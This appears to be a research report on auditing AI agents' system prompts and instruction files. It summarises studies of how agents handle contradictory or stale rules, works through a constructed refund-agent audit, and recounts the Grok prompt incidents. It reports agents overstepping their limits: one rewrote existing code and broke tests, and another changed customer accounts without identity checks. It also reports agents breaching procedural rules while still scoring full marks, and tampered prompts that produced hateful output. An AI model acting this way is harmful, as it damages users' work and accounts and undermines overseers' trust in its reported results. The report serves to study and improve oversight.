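### Can a model audit the prompt it runs on?

Mason argues that an agent resolving a conflict can't also detect it, because the judgement that lets the agent carry on also hides the conflict. The ATLAS result doesn't refute this, because it doesn't show whether an agent would notice a contradiction in the middle of a job. Claude found nearly all the planted faults in instructions modelled on those of a Claude pipeline, but it had a checklist and its only task was to look for faults. It wasn't processing tickets under the ATLAS instructions.

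Mason's data do rule out a stronger version of the claim, that a model can't find faults in a prompt written for models of its own family. Claude Opus 4.6 made the first pass over Claude Code's prompt and reported 21 findings, more than any of the nine models that followed, though it had the advantage that no fault was off limits yet.

Whether a model plays down conflicts between rules seems to depend more on its task than on which model is used. A separate review may not remove the problem entirely, because judge models become more lenient when they see many rules together. They may therefore play down conflicts even when their only job is to evaluate.

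A direct test of Mason's claim would give one model the same contradictory prompt under two conditions. In some runs, the model would work under the prompt on a task that triggers the contradiction. In the others, it would review the prompt as a text. The researchers would then compare how often it mentions the contradiction in each condition. Neither Mason nor Calboreanu has made this comparison.

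## Does a flaw in the text cause failures in use, and does repairing it help?

An audit can find many real faults in a specification without preventing any failures. A sceptic would say that capable models, like sensible employees, treat the narrower of two conflicting rules as an exception, ignore broken links and fill in obvious missing steps. If so, most of the faults an audit finds are harmless, and developers who fix them waste time rewriting text that already works.

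The sceptic's best evidence is an experiment with Claude Code in McMillan's *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. McMillan told the agent to start every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. In some sessions, a second file contradicted this by banning comments inside functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 63.7% of functions in sessions without the ban and 64.1% in sessions with it. A Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect by about 19 to 1.

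The task made much more difference than the contradiction did. The agent marked 71% of functions when it built an analytics page but only 45% when it refactored a sidebar, and an auditor could hardly have predicted that gap from the instruction files.

However, McMillan measured only whether compliance with the marker rule fell. Every marked function broke the ban on comments, so the ban was broken in about 64% of functions. That matters little for comments, but it would matter a great deal if the broken rule protected customers' data.

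### Contradictions with no sensible answer

Claude could reasonably treat the marker as an exception to the ban, because the marker rule was specific and came with a reason. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested conflicts in which neither instruction can usually be read as an exception to the other. In one scenario, one line requires field names in camelCase and another requires snake_case. The researchers gave 1,080 scenarios to 14 open-weight models and used a program to score about 1.9 million replies.

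When two conflicting lines were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first, depending on the model. When the researchers put the lines in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. A developer could therefore change which rule a model usually follows by moving a paragraph. At most 2.9% of the replies flagged the conflict or hedged, according to a keyword search.

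The largest of these models has 122 billion parameters, and most of the instructions were bare single lines, so the rates may not apply to leading commercial agents. Still, the two experiments are consistent with each other. A model can settle a conflict sensibly when one rule is clearly narrower or has a stated reason, but otherwise the layout of the text may determine which rule it follows.

Developers also warn about contradictions. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". OpenAI cautioned that GPT-5 takes instructions very literally and that vague or contradictory prompts can disrupt its reasoning, according to The Decoder. Such advice is worth testing before anyone relies on it. For example, Anthropic recommends keeping an instruction file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence, but McMillan found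 no detectable difference between files of 25 and 500 lines.

### Outdated rules that agents obey

Using a more capable model does little to prevent failures caused by a rule that is clear but out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify `print` for progress messages when every module used a logging library. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) each added a feature to every project.

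The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file in most of its choices. This counts against Mason's claim that an agent resolving a conflict can't also detect it, at least for conflicts between an instruction and the code.

The harm depended on the agent. Claude Code usually just added code that didn't match the rest of the project. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's tests then failed. These were the only test failures in the 160 runs.

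Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the text reaches the model. The agent software delivers the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train their models to rank lower. Outdated files seem to be common. Xu and Wu cite a check of 356 public repositories, 23% of which had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed.

They then added a sentence to the user's instruction file, instructing the agent to follow the code wherever the documentation conflicted with it and to report each inconsistency. With this sentence, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, no agent rewrote existing code, and all 160 runs passed the tests.

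This is the clearest evidence that a small change to the text can prevent failures, but the sentence works around the stale rules without correcting them. The researchers also tested it only on projects where the file was the outdated source. If a team decided to switch from `print` to logging and updated the file before converting the code, an agent following the same sentence would keep using `print`.

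Developers also cannot assume that a model will follow a stated order of precedence. Laddha and colleagues labelled instructions with priority levels and told the models that the lower number takes precedence. Reasoning before answering helped the Qwen models, but none of the 14 models could be relied on to follow even two levels 95% of the time.

### The cost of adding a rule

Auditors often recommend adding a rule to fill a gap or settle a conflict. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether giving coding agents more instructions improves their work. They ran four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with an open-weight Qwen model. Each combination attempted 300 established tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 new tasks from 12 less well-known projects whose developers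 had written their own instruction files.

The researchers ran every task both without an instruction file and with a model-generated one. They also ran the 138 new tasks with the developers' files.

| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a model | 300 | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated by a model | 138 | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
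| Written by developers | 138 | +2.4% | 0.21 | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. McMillan said this research shows that instruction files tend to reduce success, but these figures don't support a claim that strong.

The files did change how the agents worked. The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Project overviews, which most of the generated files contained, didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

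The study probably understates the value of some rules. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each of the 138 task descriptions in detail, which left less for an instruction file to add. They also counted a task as successful if the code passed its tests, so a rule about privacy or coding style could have worked without raising the score.

An auditor who proposes a rule should therefore name the outcome it is meant to change and measure that outcome. The agent will probably spend effort on the new rule whether or not it helps, and stating many requirements together can lower compliance with each. Deleting or correcting a sentence avoids both problems, so it makes sense to try that first.

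OpenAI's advice has moved in the same direction. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* reports that shorter prompts describing the desired outcome usually work better than long lists of procedures. OpenAI recommends that developers moving to that model start with the smallest prompt that still does what the product needs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to reconsider old instructions such as "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra is already more concise by default. Instructions written to correct an earlier model's habits can therefore overcorrect a newer model.

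### Clear rules don't guarantee obedience

Repairing a text helps only if the model then follows it. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested 16 models from six developers against published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They turned each clause into tests in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 reads a clause, such as OpenAI's rule that a model should be "rationally optimistic", and imagines situations in which it applies. In one of them, a student who has failed an exam wants encouragement.
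2. It writes requests for each situation, and a judge model rates the results from 1 to 5. Several rounds of this produce a varied set.
3. The researchers keep 20 requests per clause, spread evenly across the ratings, and check a small sample by hand.
4. The tested model answers each request, and a judge model decides whether the answer follows the clause.

The main measure, three-way consistency, has a developer's model judge its own responses against the developer's rules. The idea is that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules in its own judgement. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64.

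These scores aren't failure rates in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately kept requests that led to bad answers as well as good ones. Google's score is especially hard to interpret because the researchers tested Gemini models against rules from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot. Even for OpenAI, outsiders don't know which edition of the Model Spec the company used to train a particular model, as *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out.

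A low score can also come from a fault in the rule. OpenAI's clause on imminent harm told models to help prevent such harm, but also to give only generic advice and avoid advice that could injure someone if it was wrong. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked the answers as violations. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording, since CPR could save a life.

In this case the models behaved better than the text required, which supports the sceptic. But developers also use written rules to decide which responses to reward during training. If a judge following this text penalised CPR instructions, the next model might learn to withhold them, and the flaw would then cause failures in use.

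In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) examined what agents do over a whole task. Their tool, AgentPex, has a model list the explicit rules in the agent's system prompt and tool descriptions, covering what to say, what order to work in and what values to pass to each tool. For an airline's customer-service agent, it extracted 68 rules on output and 36 on the order of steps. Other model calls then check a record of the agent's messages and actions against the list.

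In one record, a customer asks an agent to cancel two duplicate flight bookings. The agent does so and gets full marks on the benchmark, which checks the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer. AgentPex reports that the agent wrote to the customer and called tools in the same message, which its prompt forbids, and that it never checked whether the cancellations had gone through.

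The researchers analysed 424 such records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in 58 of its tasks, but AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). As well as breaches of rules in the prompt, the count may include departures from a plan that AgentPex writes for itself, such as the missing check on Sophia's cancellations.

Many of the violations were minor, such as combining a message with a tool call, which Claude did in 128 of its 140 records and OpenAI's o4-mini never did. But o4-mini was the only one of the three models that changed customers' accounts without the required identity check, which it did seven times. The models had the same rules, so a difference like this is probably due more to the model than to the text.

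All three models are now old, and people checked only a small sample of AgentPex's results. They confirmed all 13 violations they reviewed, but there would be about a one-in-four chance of that happening even if a tenth of all reported violations were false.

AgentPex can't find gaps in a prompt because it can't create tests for rules that the prompt omits, but it can help identify rules that aren't needed. For example, Claude sometimes did simple sums itself when its prompt required a calculator tool. The developer could drop that requirement if the agent's arithmetic is reliable, but if a wrong refund would be serious, a program should do the calculation whether or not the model calls the tool.

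*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) also found uneven compliance in real projects. Researchers turned instructions into scripts and used them to check 6,541 changes that coding agents had made in 268 repositories. The agents complied more often than not, but followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. Rewording an instruction that agents never follow might help, though the developer should first find out whether they misunderstand it or just don't do it.

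### Which flaws to repair

The evidence supports repairing some faults at once and only keeping a record of others.

| Fault | Likely effect in use | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A clear rule that is wrong or out of date | The agent follows it | Repair |
| A contradiction in which neither rule is a natural exception | The layout may decide which rule wins | Repair |
| A contradiction in which one rule is plainly narrower | A capable model will usually treat it as an exception | Record |
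| A missing rule for something the model already does | None until the model changes | Record, with a test |
| Two passages that repeat the same rule | None until someone edits one of them | Record |

Auditors can depart from these defaults depending on how much harm a mistake could do. If a mistake could delete files or reveal private information, the text is worth repairing even if a misreading is unlikely. Auditors can leave a low-stakes contradiction alone, such as one about how to format a heading.

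Even if a model handles a fault in the text well, the record of that fault should name the model, because the next model may not handle it well. If the fault is a contradiction, the record should also say which rule is supposed to win, so that people can tell when a later model does worse.

### The missing experiment

The most direct way to measure an audit's value is to run the same agent on the same tasks before and after the repairs. No published study seems to have done this for an audit of an agent's written instructions. Calboreanu repaired 51 defects in the AEGIS files, but the published data cover only the defects and the audit method, not how well the pipeline handled tickets before and after the repairs.

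*AskALCF* (2026) comes closer. It describes an assistant for supercomputer users that too often asked a follow-up question when it already had enough information to answer. The researchers changed only the prompt and tested it on 288 questions. They also ran the old prompt again, because some bad answers will improve by chance on a second try. Compared with this repeat, the new prompt produced about four beneficial changes for every harmful one. Some of the harm occurred because the assistant no longer asked for more information when it needed it. However, the researchers had found the fault in the assistant's answers, not by reading the prompt.

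In *EAIR* (2026), an auditing agent examined records of other agents at work, and a repair agent then fixed the problems the auditor found. The targeted failures fell from 44 in 100 runs to 3 in 100 new runs. The first 100 runs were selected for diagnosis, so the drop overstates the benefit. A new audit after the repairs also reported 30 problems that the repairs had not targeted.

A proper test would run the same model on the same tasks with the original text, the repaired text and the original text again. Someone other than the auditor should choose the tasks before the repairs are made, and include both situations that trigger the reported faults and ordinary work, which would show whether the repairs cause new failures. Graders should judge the results by what users need, because judging them by the repaired rules would give the repaired version an unfair advantage.

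The number of runs depends on how often the fault causes a failure. If the failure rate is p₁ before the repair and p₂ after it, then for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. If targeted tasks fail 10% of the time and the repair halves that, n is about 430. If random tasks fail 1 time in 1,000 and the repair halves that, n is about 47,000. An experiment on targeted tasks is therefore well within the means of a single research group, while one that relied only on random tasks could easily miss a real benefit.

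## How is a full audit carried out and kept current?

An auditor can combine the methods described so far into one procedure, and a small constructed example shows how they fit together. Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds, with a system prompt of ten rules:

1. Handle only requests about refunds.
2. Have the helper look up the order before you decide anything.
3. Accept returns within 30 days.
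4. Issue every refund on the day the customer asks for it.
5. Do not issue a refund until the warehouse has recorded the return.
6. Refund everything the customer paid, including delivery.
7. Send any refund over £200 to a manager for approval.
8. Close the request if the customer has not answered a question within 24 hours.
9. Never share one customer's details with another.
10. Tell the customer the amount and date of every refund.

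The agent has one tool, `issue_refund`, with the description "Sends money to the customer's original payment method. Requires a Stockroom order number and an amount in pounds." The helper is a second agent with its own instruction: "Find the order in OrderDesk. Report what the customer paid, the delivery date and whether the warehouse has recorded a return."

These texts contain a contradiction, a gap, an ambiguous phrase, a stale reference and a rule that is clear but wrong. They are far easier to audit than real texts because they are short and their faults are deliberate. The example therefore illustrates the procedure but is not evidence of how well it works.

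### Preparing the text

The auditor first collects everything the agent will read. The best source is the request that the shop's software actually sends to the model, because a program may add or drop text on the way. The collection should include the model developer's behaviour specification and the returns policy on the shop's website. The returns policy doesn't govern the agent, but it tells customers what to expect.

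Next, the auditor writes down which text takes priority when two conflict. If the model is OpenAI's, the shop's rules outrank the customer's requests, so a customer can't cancel the warehouse check by asking. But the shop hasn't ranked its own rules against one another.

The auditor then splits the text into single statements. The ten rules, two statements from the tool description and two from the helper's instruction make 14 statements, or 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs. A person can read that many in an afternoon, so this audit doesn't need a program to filter them.

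### Looking for the faults

Comparing pairs of rules exposes the contradiction. A customer usually asks for a refund before sending the item back, so the agent can't both pay that day and wait for the warehouse. Neither rule is a natural exception to the other, so the agent's choice may depend on which rule comes first in the prompt.

The auditor finds the stale reference by comparing files. The tool requires an order number from Stockroom, but the helper searches OrderDesk. Either name could be out of date, so the auditor tries both and finds that OrderDesk is the shop's old order system. It still opens but contains no orders placed after May.

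The auditor searches for gaps by taking the one action that moves money and asking how it could go wrong, as in a hazard analysis. Suppose `issue_refund` times out without confirming the payment. The rules don't cover this, so an agent might try again and pay the customer twice, or give up and leave the customer without a refund.

To find ambiguous rules, the auditor writes borderline cases and gives them to independent readers, perhaps two of the shop's staff and two models from different vendors. For example, a customer might order on March 1, receive the parcel on March 6 and ask for a refund on April 3, which is 33 days after the order but 28 days after delivery. If two readers approve the refund and two refuse it, all citing "within 30 days", the phrase needs clarifying.

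The last check is to ask each rule's owner whether the rule is right, even if no reader has complained. It helps to bring a case in which the rule hurts someone. For the 24-hour rule, the case could be a customer who gets a question on Friday evening and answers on Sunday. The head of customer service explains that the shop adopted the rule for live chat, where a silent customer had usually left. Most requests now arrive by email, so the rule no longer makes sense.

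If a rule could seriously harm other people, the auditor should also ask someone who would bear the consequences, because the owner's approval isn't enough. Several departments at Meta had approved the chatbot standards that outsiders later found indefensible.

### Recording, testing and repairing

Each finding needs the exact wording, a concrete failure and the smallest change that would prevent it.

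| Fault | Quoted text | What could happen | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "on the day the customer asks for it"; "until the warehouse has recorded the return" | The agent pays for a kettle that the customer never sends back | In the same-day rule, replace "the customer asks for it" with "the warehouse records the return" |
| Stale reference | "Find the order in OrderDesk" | The helper can't find an order from June, and the agent refuses a valid refund | Replace "OrderDesk" with "Stockroom" |
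| Gap | None; the nearest text is the description of `issue_refund` | The tool pays £80 but times out, and the agent pays another £80 | Add "If the tool does not confirm a payment, do not retry. Tell a manager." |
| Ambiguity | "within 30 days" | Two customers with the same dates get different answers | Replace with "if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery" |
| Wrong rule | "has not answered a question within 24 hours" | A customer answers after the weekend and finds the request closed | Delete the rule |

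The third column also supplies the output tests. For the gap, the tester replaces the real tool with a simulated one that pays but never confirms, then counts the payments. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 runs without a double payment to rule out a failure rate above 1%. The tester should also run each test on the old text, since the current model may already handle the fault. The test set should include a few ordinary refunds, in case a repair breaks something that used to work.

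If the agent still pays twice after the repair, the shop could program the tool to reject a second payment for the same order. Rewriting the sentence again is probably the wrong response.

The auditor then rereads the whole repaired text and finds another conflict. The agent must now pay on the day the warehouse records the return, but refunds over £200 need a manager's approval. If a £300 coffee machine comes back on Saturday and the manager is away until Monday, the agent can't follow both rules. The original same-day rule had this problem too, but it was easy to miss beside the larger conflict with the warehouse rule. Adding "or, above £200, on the day a manager approves it" resolves the conflict. The auditor keeps rereading the text until they find no problems in two passes in a row.

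### What reopens the audit

An audit's result holds only for one version of the specification, one model and one set of tools. If any of these changes, part of the audit has to be repeated.

| What changes | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The wording of a rule | Its pairs with the other statements, and the tests that involve it |
| The model | All the output tests, including those for faults the shop chose not to repair |
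| A tool | Its description, every instruction that relies on it, and new ways its actions could go wrong |
| The helper's instruction | Whether it still reports everything the main agent needs |
| The business itself, such as a move from chat to email | Whether the owners still want their rules |

The original text has 14 statements, so rewording one affects 13 of the 91 pairs. The auditor can identify those pairs by comparing the new version with the previous one, but only if the auditor sees every change. At xAI, harmful changes reached the prompt for its chatbot Grok without passing through the usual review or appearing in the published text.

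### The changes to Grok's prompt

Grok replies to people who tag it in posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, 2025, someone changed the bot's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change was unauthorized and had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. xAI didn't name the person responsible or publish the changed wording. It reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

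xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and keep a team on call around the clock to respond to bad answers. It had reason to expect something from publication. In February, as Fortune (2025) reports, X users had noticed a line telling Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said that an employee had added it without asking for confirmation, and the company removed it once people pointed it out. These users had done a small specification audit, which was possible because they could read the prompt.

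The July failure began in the program that assembles the prompt. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an xAI code update appended instructions that the company had stopped using. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. Its engineers tried the prompt with different instructions removed and traced the behaviour to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and be engaging.

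A reader could have found a conflict in the appended list, which appears in full in *groks instructies*. The list included instructions to reflect the tone of a post and to stick to "truth-seeking and neutrality", but a bot can't do both when the post is hateful. One test case with an extremist thread would have made the danger obvious.

But nobody outside xAI could have read that list in time. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated those prompts by hand, and Willison urged the company to publish each one automatically when it was deployed.

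xAI's statement describes tests that Grok and its prompt normally go through before release. It doesn't name anyone who approved the July update or explain why those tests failed to stop it. Afterwards xAI deleted the appended instructions, replayed the threads that had triggered the bad replies, added monitoring and pre-release checks, and announced that it would publish the new prompt.

The old instructions may not be the whole explanation. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had openly added an instruction not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Willison at first suspected this line, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments that led xAI to blame the old instructions instead. The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that a prompt could be the full cause, since other companies' models don't turn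 to Nazism after a small edit. If Bicking is right, the model would still have had a weakness after an audit removed the trigger.

Another fault soon appeared in a new model, Grok 4. When people asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. On July 15, Willison (2025) recorded that xAI had tried to fix this by adding a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", a change that xAI published this time.

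Checks should therefore run on the prompt after the software has assembled it. The refund shop could store a fingerprint of the approved text and have its program start the agent only if the fixed parts match. This would catch both an employee's edit and a coding mistake, unless someone could also switch off the check.

### Agents built by people who aren't engineers

xAI at least had engineers who could trace the fault. Many organisations now let lawyers, buyers or personnel staff build agents with tools that require little or no programming. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe an agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company. Someone asked how the department would find out if the agent stopped working properly, and who would receive the alert. No one knew.

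Levy and Berger propose a recurring check, which they call continuous assurance. It has five parts:

- a dependency map of everything the agent needs, such as its model, prompts, tools, data sources and permissions
- a readiness contract, which lists the minimum conditions for using the agent
- checks of those conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes
- a diagnosis of each failure and its likely effect
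- a named owner, with rules for escalating problems and retiring the agent

For the refund agent, the contract might require that the helper can open the order system, a sample lookup returns a recent order, the tool accepts a test payment, and a named person still owns the agent. The sample lookup would have revealed the dead OrderDesk reference soon after the shop changed systems. If an important agent fails a check, the software can alert an administrator and restrict the agent's use. For a minor agent, a message to the owner may be enough.

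The researchers built a prototype auditor as a custom version of ChatGPT and tested it on six scenarios, including a missing source document, a tool error and an agent without a valid owner. Its decisions matched the expected ones in all six. It marked details it couldn't verify as unknown, such as how recent a source was. However, the researchers wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, and they don't claim to have measured how many faults the auditor finds or how often it raises false alarms. The prototype needs an outside scheduler to run continuously, and it depends on a model that can change.

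This kind of assurance mostly checks whether an agent still works as its creator intended. An agent following the 24-hour rule would meet every condition in the contract, because it would keep closing requests as instructed. Organisations therefore still need to reread the rules and ask the rules' owners about them.

### What outsiders can read

Developers differ greatly in how much of their governing text they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies in November and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading systems.

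| Developer | What outsiders can read | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts for Claude's web and mobile apps, with a record of changes | Descriptions of some of the tools |
| xAI | Prompts for several Grok products, including the bot on X | In July 2025, the instructions that xAI blamed |
| OpenAI | The Model Spec and the base instructions for Codex | ChatGPT's system prompts |
| Google DeepMind | The code that assembles Gemini CLI's prompt | The Gemini chatbot's system prompts |
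| Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | No system prompts for their leading models | All such prompts |

Later accounts disagree about whether xAI publishes its system prompts. In March 2026, *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) still listed it as a publisher. A month later, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat systems, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. Either way, the July incident is a reason to check a published prompt against the running product.

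Even a business that builds on a model may not see everything the model receives. Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, without supplying one, and got the right answer. The model still gave the date after he added his own system prompt. He concluded that OpenAI probably adds a hidden prompt, which he expected to outrank the developer's instructions. If the refund shop used such a model, its collection of governing text would be incomplete.

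Messages between agents can be hidden too. OpenAI's Codex can delegate parts of a job to subagents. Since early June 2026 it has encrypted the instructions it gives them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. The session history shows an unreadable string where the task description used to be. At the time of the report, the encryption was compulsory for the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, while GPT-5.5 and the smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, still used readable text. Some developers complained that subagents couldn't decrypt their instructions.

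OpenAI had not given a reason. It may want to stop competitors from training models on these messages, or to avoid storing users' text in readable form on its servers. A bug report asked it to save a readable copy on the developer's machine, which seems a reasonable compromise, at least on privacy. Without a readable copy, an auditor who sees a subagent delete the wrong file can't tell whether the subagent disobeyed its instructions or followed bad ones.

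A system card, a formal document on safety and evaluation, can describe an agent's risks in detail without including the instructions the agent runs on. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of only four out of 30 agents had published a system card for the agent itself.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

Regulators can get access that the public lacks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter for the most advanced models, those the law classes as posing "systemic risk". Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, companies that sign the Code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report has to include a specification of how the company intends the model to operate:

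- the principles it should follow
- how it should prioritise different principles and instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions
- the system prompt

This measure requires companies to document the specification's text, but neither it nor the measures on updating and publishing the reports require anyone to check that text for contradictions, gaps or bad rules. Companies must update the report after certain material changes, and generally at least every six months for their most capable models. The AI Office normally receives the report unredacted, but the public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

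The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the code is voluntary and that a company may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules began on August 2, 2026.

Chan, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, thinks the Code requires more than it explicitly states. On this reading, the specification is meant to help the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, so it must cover all intended behaviour that significantly affects systemic risk, in enough detail to judge that effect. It must also explain how the model should handle serious conflicts, such as between honesty and withholding dangerous information. An official who applied these criteria would look for gaps, ambiguities and unresolved contradictions, which comes close to a specification audit.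 Chan also suggests asking companies how they prevent unauthorized prompt changes, and comparing the prompts they submit with ones that outsiders have extracted.

Chan's argument is plausible, but it is one researcher's interpretation and doesn't bind the AI Office. The duty would also leave out most everyday faults, because Chan limits it to matters that affect systemic risk and to the system prompts of the model developer's own products. The refund shop's prompt would fall outside it, even if the shop's agent ran on a model the Code covers. The Code doesn't deal with US state law, so a developer in the US has to check separately whether its state requires any review.
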